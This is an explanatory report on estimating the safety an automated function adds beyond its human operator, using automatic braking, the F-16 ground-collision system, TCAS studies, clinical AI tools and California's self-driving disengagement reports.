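# Measuring how much safety an AI function adds beyond the human operator

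## What is being measured, and why the human makes it hard

Measuring how much safety an AI function adds means estimating how much harm it prevents that the person working beside it would not have prevented, and subtracting the harm it causes. The problem arises wherever a machine and a person guard against the same danger, such as automatic brakes and a driver, software that marks suspicious scans and the radiologist who reads them, or a monitor that flags an AI agent's actions and the reviewer who decides on them. The *function* is the automated safety feature under study. The *operator* is the human who does or supervises the task and can also prevent the harm. The *joint system* is the two working together in real use.

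### A car that braked first

Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2018), in *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, collected a year of data from 1,021 Cadillacs with automatic emergency braking. One of the cars, an SRX, was doing 56 mph on a rural road behind a vehicle that had slowed to 22 mph, possibly to turn off. About three seconds before the projected impact, the car warned its driver. The driver came off the accelerator 0.64 seconds after the warning and braked at 1.36 seconds, 0.16 seconds after the automatic brakes had started. As soon as the driver braked, a related feature that boosts panic braking also activated. The Cadillac still hit the vehicle in front, with a speed difference of 10.6 mph.

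The function did not prevent this crash. It may have prevented a much worse one, since the car lost about 36 mph before impact, but the driver and the function slowed the car together. At the stop's average deceleration of 7.1 m/s², the function's head start of 0.16 seconds accounts for only about 2.5 mph. The boost may have contributed far more. The warning may have too if the driver was looking elsewhere, but it may have contributed nothing if the driver had already seen the gap closing. The log records speeds, distances and pedal positions, which do not show what the same driver would have done without the function. On the SRX, even the order of events is uncertain because automatic braking moves the brake pedal itself. Flannagan and colleagues excluded that model from their count of driver braking for this reason.

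When an event ends without a crash, it is also hard to tell whether one was prevented, and by whom. Of the 20 events in which the cars lost the most speed, 18 ended without a crash, and in 16 of those 18 the driver braked too. Flannagan and colleagues state that they cannot separate the driver's braking from the system's. They also had no comparison group, because owners kept the full system switched on for 96% of their driving time. Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of AEB Effectiveness Using Counterfactual Simulations of SHRP2 Naturalistic Crashes* that hardly anyone documents avoided crashes outside studies that record ordinary people's everyday driving.

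The missing piece is the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened in the same situation had one thing been different. Occasionally the counterfactual is hardly in doubt. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 G and fell from over three miles up to under 4,400 feet within seconds. The jet then rolled upright and climbed. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, did not know whether the student had woken up or the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had taken over. The cockpit recording showed that it was Auto GCAS. An unconscious pilot would not have pulled out in the four seconds left, so the function saved the student's life.

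Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's maker, credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 such incidents. Each save assumes that the aircraft would have crashed without the system, and the strength of that claim depends on the pilot's state. If the pilot was conscious and half a second from pulling the stick, the save would be much closer to the Cadillac case.

### Four ways to divide the work

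Where an evaluator should look for the counterfactual depends on how function and operator share the task.

Sometimes the function warns and the human acts, as with a collision alarm in a truck. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, published a one-year field test in which 169 drivers used 150 trucks with such warnings and automatic braking. In over 3 million miles, they had no rear-end crashes of the kind the systems are designed to prevent. The drivers and equipment did well together, but because every truck had the equipment, the test can't show how the drivers would have done without it. Drivers also often brake before the alarm sounds. *An investigation of truck drivers' behaviour before and during real-world advanced emergency braking events* (Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster, 2025) analysed tens of thousands of records from trucks in France and Germany and found that drivers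 were already braking at 76.6% of collision warnings. Those warnings did not start the braking, though an earlier warning light may have in some cases.

In a different arrangement, the function acts if the human does not. Auto GCAS, for example, compares the jet's predicted path with a digital terrain map and prompts the pilot to evade. If the pilot takes no action, it flies the recovery and hands control back. Automatic emergency braking works on the same principle, with far less time between the prompt and the action.

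An autopilot reverses the roles, so that the function does the task and the human supervises. The pilot watches and takes over when something goes wrong, and the driver of a self-steering car must do the same when the system reaches its limits. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this "handover" in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, and note that the human must be aware enough of the situation to take control safely.

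In hospitals the human more often reviews what the function flags. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that marks suspect regions on a head CT scan and gives a probability of bleeding, after which a radiologist or emergency clinician decides. A monitor that passes an AI agent's suspicious actions to a human reviewer has the same structure, but there is an added difficulty if the reviewer sees only flagged actions, because the function then also determines where the reviewer can help.

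One product can combine these arrangements. The Cadillac warned the driver, then braked automatically, then amplified the driver's braking, all within about a second and a half.

### Operator alone, function alone, both together

An evaluator can in principle score three systems on the same cases: the operator alone, the function alone and the joint system. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives their errors the symbols L_H, L_AI and L_HAI. If the errors count harm, then

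added safety = L_H − L_HAI

over the same exposure, meaning the same miles, hours or cases in which harm could have occurred. The function's *standalone performance*, L_AI, does not appear in the formula.

That omission surprises people because developers usually measure and advertise standalone performance. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a decision task on which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people working with the AI 69%. From the standalone scores, one would expect the AI to remove 18 errors per hundred cases, but it removed 14 because people did not always know when to trust it.

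The pattern is common. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on work with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Neither figure can be applied directly to brakes or brain scans, because the outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and results varied a great deal between experiments. But in those settings too, a function can help its operator and still leave the pair performing worse than the function alone.

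A weak function can also help a stronger operator. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people gained 16 to 24 percentage points from working with AI, and that they still gained when the model scored below the typical person. But in a second dataset, where people received the AI's advice but could not interact with it, teams gained nothing on the cases the AI got wrong. Most safety alerts are closer to this one-way advice.

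How much safety a function adds depends heavily on which cases it gets right. An alert that catches nine in ten dangerous scans adds nothing if the radiologist already catches the same nine. An alert that catches only one in ten could be worth a lot if that is the scan the radiologist misses. The tendency of operator and function to fail on the same cases is called their *dependence*, and scoring each separately does not reveal it. Standalone tests still have a use. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) insists on them for self-driving cars, while arguing that they measure something different from tests of human and machine together.

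### Who corrected whom

Evaluators who lack scores for all three systems often use records of *interventions*, events in which the operator or the function overrides the other or steps in. Before counting these events, they have to sort them by which of the two intervened.

Suppose a car is driving itself and drifts toward a barrier, and the driver grabs the wheel. Without the driver, the car would have hit the barrier, so the event shows what the human adds to the machine. It doesn't show how often that driver, steering unaided, would have drifted into a barrier. Even ten thousand such takeovers would not show that the automation prevented a single crash. Only events in which the machine corrects the human, like the F-16 recovery, are direct evidence of what the machine adds.

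Supervised automation mostly produces records of the driver correcting the automation, because the system logs when the driver takes over. The most relevant evidence of added safety is the automation catching something the driver missed, such as braking for a pedestrian the driver had not noticed. But the automation is already in control when this happens, so the system logs it as ordinary driving.

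Even when a human overrides the AI, it is not always obvious which of them was right. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the cases where the AI and the human staff disagreed, the AI was right. Anyone who treated the staff's answers as the reference would have counted those cases as AI errors corrected by humans. Agreement is ambiguous too, because a clinician who accepts every suggestion may be judging them well or may no longer be checking them.

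Events in which the machine steps in for an inactive human are the right place to look for added safety, but not every such event is a prevented crash. Among 286 of the longer, faster events in the Cadillac study (SRX excluded), drivers did not touch the brake in 138. The cars slowed by only 0.45 mph on average in those 138 events, and the drivers may have steered or accelerated, so the system's braking is unlikely to have prevented a crash in most of them. The truck records also suggest that the system rarely prevents a crash alone, since drivers were already braking in about 98% of cases when full emergency braking came on. Schindler and colleagues examined 56 of the exceptions and found nine in which the driver never braked. They think a crash would most likely have followed in those nine without the system, though they acknowledge that the drivers may have been counting on it to brake.

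### The operator changes too

A *reliance effect* is a change in the operator's own performance caused by having the function. If a driver leaves the braking to the system, the record will show that the system averted a real danger, but the system may have added little safety, because the same driver might have handled that danger in a truck without it.

It is hard to tell how large the effect is in practice. Before full emergency braking, the truck drivers in the closely examined cases followed the vehicle ahead at an average gap of 0.92 seconds, which Schindler and colleagues suggest could come from trust in the system. But dangerously short gaps could equally be what triggers emergency braking, whether or not the driver trusts the system. Flannagan and colleagues doubted that their Cadillac owners would adapt at all, because 44% of the cars triggered no events in the year. The lack of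 events is a good reason to doubt that those owners learned from experience, but drivers can also relax because of what they have read about the system.

In aviation, the concern is about pilots' skill as well as their attention. A US safety committee for private and other general aviation warned that overreliance on autopilot and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*).

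Because of reliance, evaluators need to be exact about the *baseline*, the situation with which they compare the joint system. It is usually the same operator without the function. But a pilot whose hand-flying has faded after years with an autopilot is a worse operator alone than one who never had it, so using the faded pilot as the baseline makes the function seem to add more safety. In the simpler case of the Cadillac, the warning counts toward the system's contribution if the baseline is a driver with no aids, but not if that driver already gets the warning and lacks only automatic braking. A baseline can also become hard to observe. According to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurers' road-safety institute IIHS, automatic braking is now on nearly all new US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, so new cars without it, driven by otherwise similar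 people, are becoming hard to find.

An evaluation can fail if it leaves out *exposure*. When the Air Force asked the pilot and physician Pete Mapes to review the ground-collision program in 2003, the study he received "did not have denominators", Shapiro reports. It listed accidents without the flying hours over which they had happened. With the hours added, Mapes could see that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, which are the cases Auto GCAS covers. With exposure data, evaluators can also calculate a risk ratio, the risk with the function divided by the risk without it.

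### Who needs the estimate

Developers need this measurement to decide what to build and what to claim. Regulators and fleet owners need it to decide whether to install a function, a decision that compares the operator alone with the joint system. The US Navy will begin fitting Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. For cars, NHTSA has proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031, instead of 2029, to meet a stricter braking standard, according to its press release of November 24, 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency wants data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, which are harms to subtract from the function's benefit.

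Deciding whether to remove the human requires a different comparison, between the joint system and the function alone. Records of humans correcting machines don't help measure added safety, but they are the relevant evidence here. This decision is already arising in practice. The US Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automated driving, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Hospitals face the same decision whenever they consider letting a tool act before anyone has checked its output. Poursoltan and colleagues list scaling up, automating and decommissioning among the choices that evidence has to support, and they do not treat more automation as the natural goal.

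A third, less noticed decision is whether to relax some other safeguard because the function is there. A hospital might drop a second reading of scans, or a team overseeing AI agents might let more actions run without review because a monitor is in place. The team needs to know how many harmful actions the monitor catches that the reviewers would have let through, and whether the reviewers have become less careful since it was introduced. If the monitor mostly catches what the reviewers already caught, cutting review because of the monitor counts the same protection twice. Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and the same standard can apply to the monitor.

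## Defining the quantity before collecting data

Before comparing harm with and without the function, an evaluator has to decide what counts as harm, what exposure to measure it over, which operator to include, and which other safeguards to leave in place. Each choice can change the answer by a large factor, and a careless one can make a harmful function look useful. Evaluators who put off these choices tend to use whatever definition they can measure from their existing logs.

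In an invented example, an operator handles 100,000 cases, 1,000 of which contain a hazard. The cases could be scans, stretches of road or actions that an AI agent is about to take. Working alone, the operator catches 800 hazards and misses 200. Each miss causes one harm, so the baseline is 200 harms. Nobody has yet measured how this operator performs with an AI function, so the calculations below use a trial value of 100 harms for the joint system.

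### Harm, exposure, operator, safeguards

The Cadillac that hit the vehicle in front at 10.6 mph shows why evaluators should define harm before collecting data. Its automatic brakes get no credit if the evaluator counts crashes, but they may get substantial credit if the evaluator measures impact speed.

When the real harm is rare, evaluators count a substitute. In aviation they usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *ACAS safety studies* (Carpenter 2004), a review written for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gives about one collision for every ten of these. It notes that a collision-avoidance system looks worse as the definition of a near collision widens. One set of early simulations could have shown a fourfold increase in risk if the analysts had counted passes within two nautical miles horizontally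 and 400 feet vertically. This is because a system that moves aircraft around creates some wide passes, which don't kill people, while it removes narrow ones, which can.

The next choice is the exposure, the set of cases over which harms are counted. In the example, 200 harms are 0.2% of all 100,000 cases or 20% of the 1,000 hazardous cases. Testing the function only on the hazardous cases misses any harm it causes in the other 99,000. If it causes one harm per thousand of those cases, perhaps by stopping a car for no reason, it adds 99 harms, which would cancel nearly all the benefit of preventing 100 harms in the hazardous cases.

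The baseline also depends on the operator. The 200 misses were made by whoever was doing the job. A rested specialist might miss only 100, and someone who has come to rely on the function might miss 260 when it is off. Compared with the trial value of 100 harms, the function therefore prevents 100, none or 160, respectively. The 260 figure is right for a hospital that wants to know what would happen if the software failed, but not for one deciding whether to buy it, since the software itself caused some of those misses. In the running example, the operator is the average person now doing the work, before getting used to any function.

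The last choice is how to treat existing safeguards. Suppose a colleague rechecks the operator's work and catches half of what the operator missed. The baseline is then 100 harms, so no function can prevent more than 100. An evaluator who leaves the colleague out of the baseline credits the function with protection the colleague already provides. The 200 harms in the example are those that remain after every existing safeguard has been applied.

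### Differences, ratios and induced harm

Once these choices are made, the calculation uses H₀ for the harms without the function, H₁ for the harms with it, and N for the number of cases.

absolute reduction = (H₀ − H₁) / N

risk ratio = H₁ / H₀

With the trial value, the absolute reduction is 100 in 100,000, or one harm per thousand cases, and the risk ratio is 0.5.

The harms in H₁ have two different origins. *Unresolved* harms would have happened without the function and still happen with it. *Induced* harms happen only because the function is there. Dividing each by the baseline splits the ratio:

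risk ratio = unresolved / H₀ + induced / H₀

Carpenter quotes a 1993 estimate for airborne collision avoidance by an expert panel of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. For every 100 dangerous near-misses, the system would resolve 93, fail to resolve 7 and create 4 new ones. The risk ratio is 0.07 + 0.04 = 0.11, and the net saving is 89 near-misses. Reporting only the 93 would leave out the induced harm, which is the 4 new near-misses.

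Two functions can have the same ratio but different splits between the harms they fail to prevent and the harms they cause. Of 200 original harms, one function might leave 100 and cause none, while another might leave 60 and cause 40. They add the same safety, but the second injures 40 people who would otherwise have been unharmed, and its makers need to work on false or badly chosen actions more than on missed hazards. The split also affects how people will judge the function after an accident. Carpenter warns that anyone who makes collision avoidance compulsory is likely to eventually face the accusation that it caused a collision. After a real collision, investigators may not be able to tell whether the system caused it or merely failed to prevent it. Simulations can distinguish the two because they also show what happens without the system.

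### A machine that advises and a pilot who acts

Evaluators have worked with these definitions longest in aircraft collision avoidance. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates when each will be closest. ACAS is ICAO's general name for such systems. TCAS first alerts the pilot to the traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate to issue complementary advisories. The pilot must fly the manoeuvre, except on some Airbus aircraft whose autopilot can do so.

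Collisions are too rare to compare counts with and without TCAS, so evaluators build an *encounter model*. They collect radar tracks of aircraft that came close to each other, compute statistics on how those aircraft flew, and generate many artificial encounters with the same statistics. They simulate each encounter first with neither aircraft equipped and then with TCAS on board. Since the encounters are otherwise the same, any difference in outcome comes from the system and the simulated pilot's response to it.

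Radar recordings can distort the baseline because the pilots in them were already following TCAS. For EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), analysts therefore removed the effect of recorded advisories from the tracks before building their model. They also kept encounters in which the aircraft would have passed at a safe vertical distance, because a system can induce a near-collision in them. The model's millions of artificial encounters are based on 22,876 real ones, and EUROCONTROL acknowledges that a single unmodelled type of encounter could change the result.

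Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used a US model built from nine months of radar data, covering 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they generated 500,000 artificial encounters, oversampling rare dangerous ones to have enough to study, and weighted the results to correct for this. The simulated pilot either ignored the advisory or followed ICAO's standard model, waiting five seconds and then accelerating at 0.25 g towards the required vertical speed.

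Without TCAS, 0.30% of encounters ended in near mid-air collisions. Aircraft had 0.0163 encounters per flight hour, so the baseline is 0.0163 × 0.0030, or about 49 near mid-air collisions per million flight hours. Multiplying this baseline by the risk ratio in each row gives what the rate with TCAS would be if every encounter were of the kind in that row.

| Situation (version 7.1) | Risk ratio | Near-collisions per million flight hours | Prevented per million flight hours |
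|---|---|---|---|
| No TCAS | 100% | 48.9 | – |
| Both aircraft equipped, both pilots respond | 1.59% | 0.8 | 48.1 |
| Both equipped, one pilot does not respond | 9.61% | 4.7 | 44.2 |
| Other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.29% | 6.0 | 42.9 |

Espindle and colleagues give rates a few per cent higher for the two equipped cases, because their baseline for those cases includes altimeter error.

The purpose of the study was to decide whether airlines should replace version 7.0. The new version was developed partly because the old one sometimes failed to reverse an advisory when the other aircraft was not cooperating. That flaw probably contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. In the simulations with one unresponsive pilot, the upgrade lowered the risk ratio from 9.85% to 9.61%. Getting that pilot to respond would lower it to 1.59%.

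When both pilots respond to the advisory, the unresolved part of the ratio is 1.28 percentage points and the induced part is 0.31. When one pilot does not respond, the unresolved part rises about fourfold, to 5.34, and the induced part about fourteenfold, to 4.27. The induced part may rise because the pilot who follows the advisory manoeuvres into the path of the one who ignores it.

The table also shows that the number of near-collisions a TCAS unit prevents depends on the safeguards already in the baseline. If no other aircraft carries TCAS, fitting a unit prevents about 43 near-collisions per million flight hours. If the other aircraft already carries one and its pilot responds, the baseline is only 6.0, and a second unit prevents about 5. The risk ratio is almost the same for the two units (0.12 and 0.13), so a buyer can't see this difference from the ratio alone. Carpenter reports a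 similar pattern from Europe, where the ratio for an aircraft that fitted the system was 0.267 before other aircraft had to carry it and 0.272 after the mandate was complete.

Evaluators can also draw the line between unresolved and induced harm differently. Altimeters are slightly inaccurate, so analysts give each simulated pass a probability of being a near-collision. In one of EUROCONTROL's examples, the instruments would show a gap of 60 feet without the system and 330 feet with it. Given the assumed altimeter error, the chance that the aircraft are really within 100 feet of each other falls from about 52% to about 5%. Strictly, all of the remaining 5% is induced. If the altimeters were wrong by enough to make a displayed 330 feet a near-collision, the aircraft would have passed safely without the system, at least 170 feet apart. EUROCONTROL thinks it unfair to blame the system for such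 cases and counts them as unresolved, unless the advisory made the aircraft cross in altitude. Both rules give the same total, but EUROCONTROL's gives a smaller induced share.

### The logic and the whole system

All the ratios in the table assume that the equipment works and that a pilot who responds does so exactly as the designers intended. Carpenter calls this kind of figure a *logic* risk ratio, because it measures how the algorithm performs under stated conditions, which need not be realistic. A *system* risk ratio also includes problems that can occur in service, such as when the other aircraft has no working transponder, or when the pilot sees the wrong aircraft and reacts to it, responds late, or doesn't respond at all.

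The logic ratio can be much lower than the system ratio. In a 2002 European study that Carpenter summarises, the logic ratio was 0.033 when both aircraft had the system and 0.229 when only one did. The system ratio for the whole airspace, including unequipped aircraft and unresponsive pilots, was 0.299. A British study that paid particular attention to human error found a ratio of 0.355, but it excluded encounters between two equipped aircraft.

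EUROCONTROL has published figures of both kinds. Its *ACAS Safety Letter*, from soon after Europe made the system compulsory in 2000, gives a 25-fold reduction in collision risk when both aircraft are equipped and both pilots follow their advisories. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) puts the reduction at about fivefold overall and more than threefold for any one aircraft that fits TCAS. The figures are compatible, but only the later ones come close to the added safety that passengers get.

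Missing equipment and pilots who don't follow advisories reduce induced risk while increasing total risk, because an advisory that no pilot receives or follows cannot cause a collision. In the 2002 study, induced risk was 0.137 of the baseline in the logic test against an unequipped aircraft but only 0.045 for the whole airspace, although the system itself had not become safer. Low induced risk is therefore weak evidence of a good function if operators often ignore it.

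ICAO's standards for the algorithm require a logic ratio below 0.04 when the other aircraft is equipped and its pilot responds, 0.18 when it is unequipped, and 0.32 when it is equipped but its pilot does not respond. By these limits, a pilot who ignores TCAS is more dangerous to others than one who never had it, presumably because the other aircraft's unit has coordinated with a manoeuvre that the pilot does not make. The US simulations give the opposite order, with 9.61% for an unresponsive pilot and 12.29% for an unequipped aircraft, so the added risk from ignoring TCAS is not a fixed property of the system.

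### How pilots really respond

Calculating a system ratio requires a figure for how often pilots follow the advice, and that figure depends on how compliance is defined. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 1,176 advisories from a year of European radar data. Under the industry's original method, 38% of pilots had complied eight seconds after the advisory, and 55% had complied four seconds later.

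Part of that gap comes from the method. Suppose a pilot climbing at 1,500 feet per minute gets an advisory to descend at the same rate, takes the permitted five seconds to react and then accelerates exactly as the standard model prescribes. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is only about level, so the pilot fails the test, but at twelve seconds the pilot passes. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that allows for reaction time and acceleration. With this method, 55% pass at eight seconds and 54% at twelve. According to IATA and EUROCONTROL, a further 31% and 28%, respectively, were moving in the right direction but too weakly.

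So an analyst could report compliance at eight seconds as 38%, 55% or 86% from the same recorded flights. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), uses the 38% figure and adds that 34% manoeuvred in the opposite direction. None of these figures is quite right for a safety estimate. A weak climb gives some protection, but a simulation in which pilots either obey perfectly or do nothing cannot represent it.

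The average also doesn't show how compliance varies with the situation. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, studied 80,955 US encounters that began with an instruction to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. By that fairly lenient test, 56% responded, or 62% excluding approaches to parallel runways, where pilots can often see the other aircraft. When pilots were told to reverse direction, such as to climb during a descent, only 29% responded.

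The study then simulated almost four million dangerous encounters under four assumptions about how pilots respond to TCAS. In the first, every pilot responded. In the second, 86% did, whatever the encounter. In the third, 66% followed climb and descend instructions, and all pilots followed the other instructions. The fourth replaced the 66% with a separate probability for each encounter, based on its geometry and the advisory issued. The estimated risk rose with each successive assumption. In the last step, it rose even though the average response rate stayed about the same, because pilots tended to respond least in the encounters that were most dangerous without TCAS.

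If pilots follow the advisory in 92 of 100 mild encounters and 40 of 100 dangerous ones, the average compliance rate is 66%. An analyst who applies that average to every encounter would expect pilots not to follow the advisory in 34 of the dangerous encounters, when the actual number is 60.

This result is uncertain because Londner and Moss learned how pilots respond from radar recordings in which the aircraft were mostly in no danger, then applied what they learned to simulated encounters that were dangerous. They cite an earlier finding that 51% of US advisories come when the aircraft are already safely separated by 500 feet in altitude. US crews may also disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, but radar does not record whether they can see it. Pilots might ignore needless advisories but obey when a collision is close, and few real encounters are dangerous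 enough to test this. If they do, the standard models may be less optimistic than the study suggests, or may even be too pessimistic.

The assumed operator also affects the measured benefit of replacing TCAS. The newer system, ACAS Xa, selects advisories from a computer-optimised table instead of using TCAS's hand-written rules. EUROCONTROL found that ACAS Xa improved safety over TCAS 7.1 by 16% to 24% when all pilots followed their advisories, and by about 47% when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories. Fewer needless alerts might make pilots more willing to obey the rest, but the study could not test this because its simulated pilots either followed the standard model or ignored every advisory. EUROCONTROL's view is that, as long as pilots follow advisories inaccurately, better compliance would help more than better software.

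### Why a ratio does not travel

A risk ratio from one place can be badly wrong for another, although its lack of units makes it look portable. In the TCAS studies, for nearly the same software and with one pilot not responding, the ratio was 9.61% in the 2008 US model, 7.7% in an older US model and 20.2% in a European one.

Espindle and colleagues give part of the reason. In the US model, 60% to 75% of aircraft in encounters were flying level, against 35% to 55% in Europe, and TCAS predicts an aircraft's altitude less well when it is climbing or descending. In the US simulations of version 7.0 against unequipped aircraft, the ratio was 10.81% for level intruders and 16.10% for the others. This can't be the whole explanation, because even if every intruder had been climbing or descending, the US ratio would have been about 16%, against 23.1% in the European model for the same test. The models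 also differ in traffic, in airspace rules and in how their builders processed the radar data.

Europe and the United States compare differently in absolute figures than in ratios. European aircraft had 0.0023 encounters per flight hour, a seventh of the US rate, and 0.28% of those became near-collisions without TCAS, giving a baseline of 6.4 near-collisions per million flight hours. With one pilot not responding, TCAS would prevent about 5 near-collisions per million flight hours in Europe and about 44 in the United States. A European airline that used the US ratio would underestimate how many near-collisions remain, and one that used the US absolute reduction would overestimate the benefit more than eightfold.

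An induced ratio can be converted into a collision rate only by multiplying it by the baseline collision rate in the model that produced it. Carpenter describes the mistake of taking an induced ratio of 0.04, assuming one collision per million flight hours without the system, and concluding that the system causes 0.04 collisions per million hours. The 0.04 came from a model with its own collision rate built in, and lowering that rate raises the ratio. Induced collisions come mainly from awkward encounters in which the aircraft would have missed each other anyway, and these do not become rarer just because the dangerous ones do. The 2002 European study fixed its baseline at 3 collisions per 100 million flight hours, so its induced ratio of 0.045 does convert into a rate, 1.35 induced collisions per billion flight hours.

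In the running example, suppose the function fails to resolve 30% of the operator's 200 harms and induces 40 of its own. The total is 60 + 40 = 100 harms, so the risk ratio is 100/200 = 0.5. Better training then reduces the operator's own harms from 200 to 50, while the function still induces 40. The joint system now has 15 + 40 = 55 harms, five more than the operator would have alone. The risk ratio has risen from 0.5 to 1.1, although the function has not changed. Carpenter knew of no airspace in which collision avoidance increased risk overall, but thought that a perfectly safe airspace might be better off without it. ICAO requires air traffic services to keep aircraft apart without relying on collision avoidance.

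## Reading disengagement and intervention records

Intervention logs are often the first evidence an evaluator gets, because supervised systems produce them without any experiment. Companies that test self-driving cars count the times a safety driver takes the wheel, and developers of AI agents count the times a user refuses an action. Most of these logs record humans correcting machines, so they are weak evidence of the safety a machine adds. They can also mislead evaluators about the machine's progress, because the number of interventions depends on both the machine and the person watching it.

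### What a log should hold

For each intervention, an evaluator needs to know who acted first, when and why, and what the situation was just before. The evaluator also needs the total exposure the log covers.

*Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2020) describes a log kept for a small self-driving vehicle that delivered mail on the University of California San Diego campus. A device on board recorded the vehicle's position, speed, accelerator and brake commands, and whether the automation was on, each with a time stamp. A second team member noted the details of each intervention. Over 89.9 km of automated driving, the safety driver took over about every 380 metres and drove for 12 seconds on average before handing back control.

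Precise times matter because the driver and the car can act within a fraction of a second of each other, as when the Cadillac driver braked 0.16 seconds after the car did. The reason for a takeover is harder to record. A driver can report that the car wasn't slowing, but not whether it would have slowed a moment later. Someone else should judge that afterwards from the recording, so the recording has to include what the automation was about to do, such as its planned path or pending command. Evaluators also need this information to simulate what would have happened without the intervention. Each entry should also give the software version, since an average over several versions may not describe any of them.

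### The interventions that nobody made

Suppose the 100,000 cases in the running example are actions that an AI agent is about to take, and the operator is a reviewer who can stop each one. The reviewer stops 800 of the 1,000 hazardous actions and lets the other 200 through. The reviewer also stops 400 harmless actions out of caution.

| | Intervention taken | Intervention not taken |
|---|---|---|
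| Needed | 800 | 200 (never logged) |
| Not needed | 400 | 98,600 |

The log has 1,200 entries, which look alike until someone judges each one. It has no entries for the 200 hazardous actions that the reviewer let through. An evaluator who knows the exposure can tell only that they are among the 98,800 actions that went ahead. Some may appear later in an incident file if someone notices the harm and traces it back.

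A hazard missed on the road may leave no record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calls missed interventions false negatives, such as when neither the car nor the driver recognises a dangerous situation and it ends well by luck. False positives are unnecessary takeovers, for example because the driver doubts that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern or finds the ride uncomfortable.

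If the AI function stops hazardous actions in place of the reviewer, it adds safety only by stopping the 200 that the reviewer would have let through. An ordinary log of its interventions does not record which ones those are.

### California's disengagement reports

California ran the best-known public collection of intervention records. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements every year. The last annual release, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. It states that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, but a table listing each company's miles and disengagements makes that comparison easy.

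One problem was the definition of a disengagement. The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases in which a failure of the technology was detected or safe operation required the driver to take over. Each company had to judge for itself whether safety required a takeover, and would look worse if it reported one. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for changing the rules describes the old duty more broadly than the rule's text, as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". Companies could easily have differed in the same way over what to count.

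The reports also left out a growing part of the driving. Companies did not have to report disengagements that occurred while driving under a deployment permit, which lets them charge passengers. Waymo, which holds one, drove 32.3 million miles with passengers between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Nearly half of the 9 million test miles in the last annual release had no driver in the car to take over.

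The California DMV at first planned to expand the reports. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2024), welcomed a draft that would have made them monthly and extended them to deployment permits. But companies objected that drivers often take over for routine reasons and that, of the measures under discussion, disengagements were the least connected to safety. The DMV accepted the argument and dropped the reports.

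### What replaced them

The new rules took effect on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out who must file which reports. The first monthly reports are due in August and the first quarterly reports in September.

| Measure | What counts | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A human takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Monthly | – | Quarterly, for cars that need a human ready to take over |
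| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it | – | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | The automation brakes beyond a fixed threshold | Monthly | Monthly | – |
| Miles travelled | Distance driven, which supplies the exposure | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

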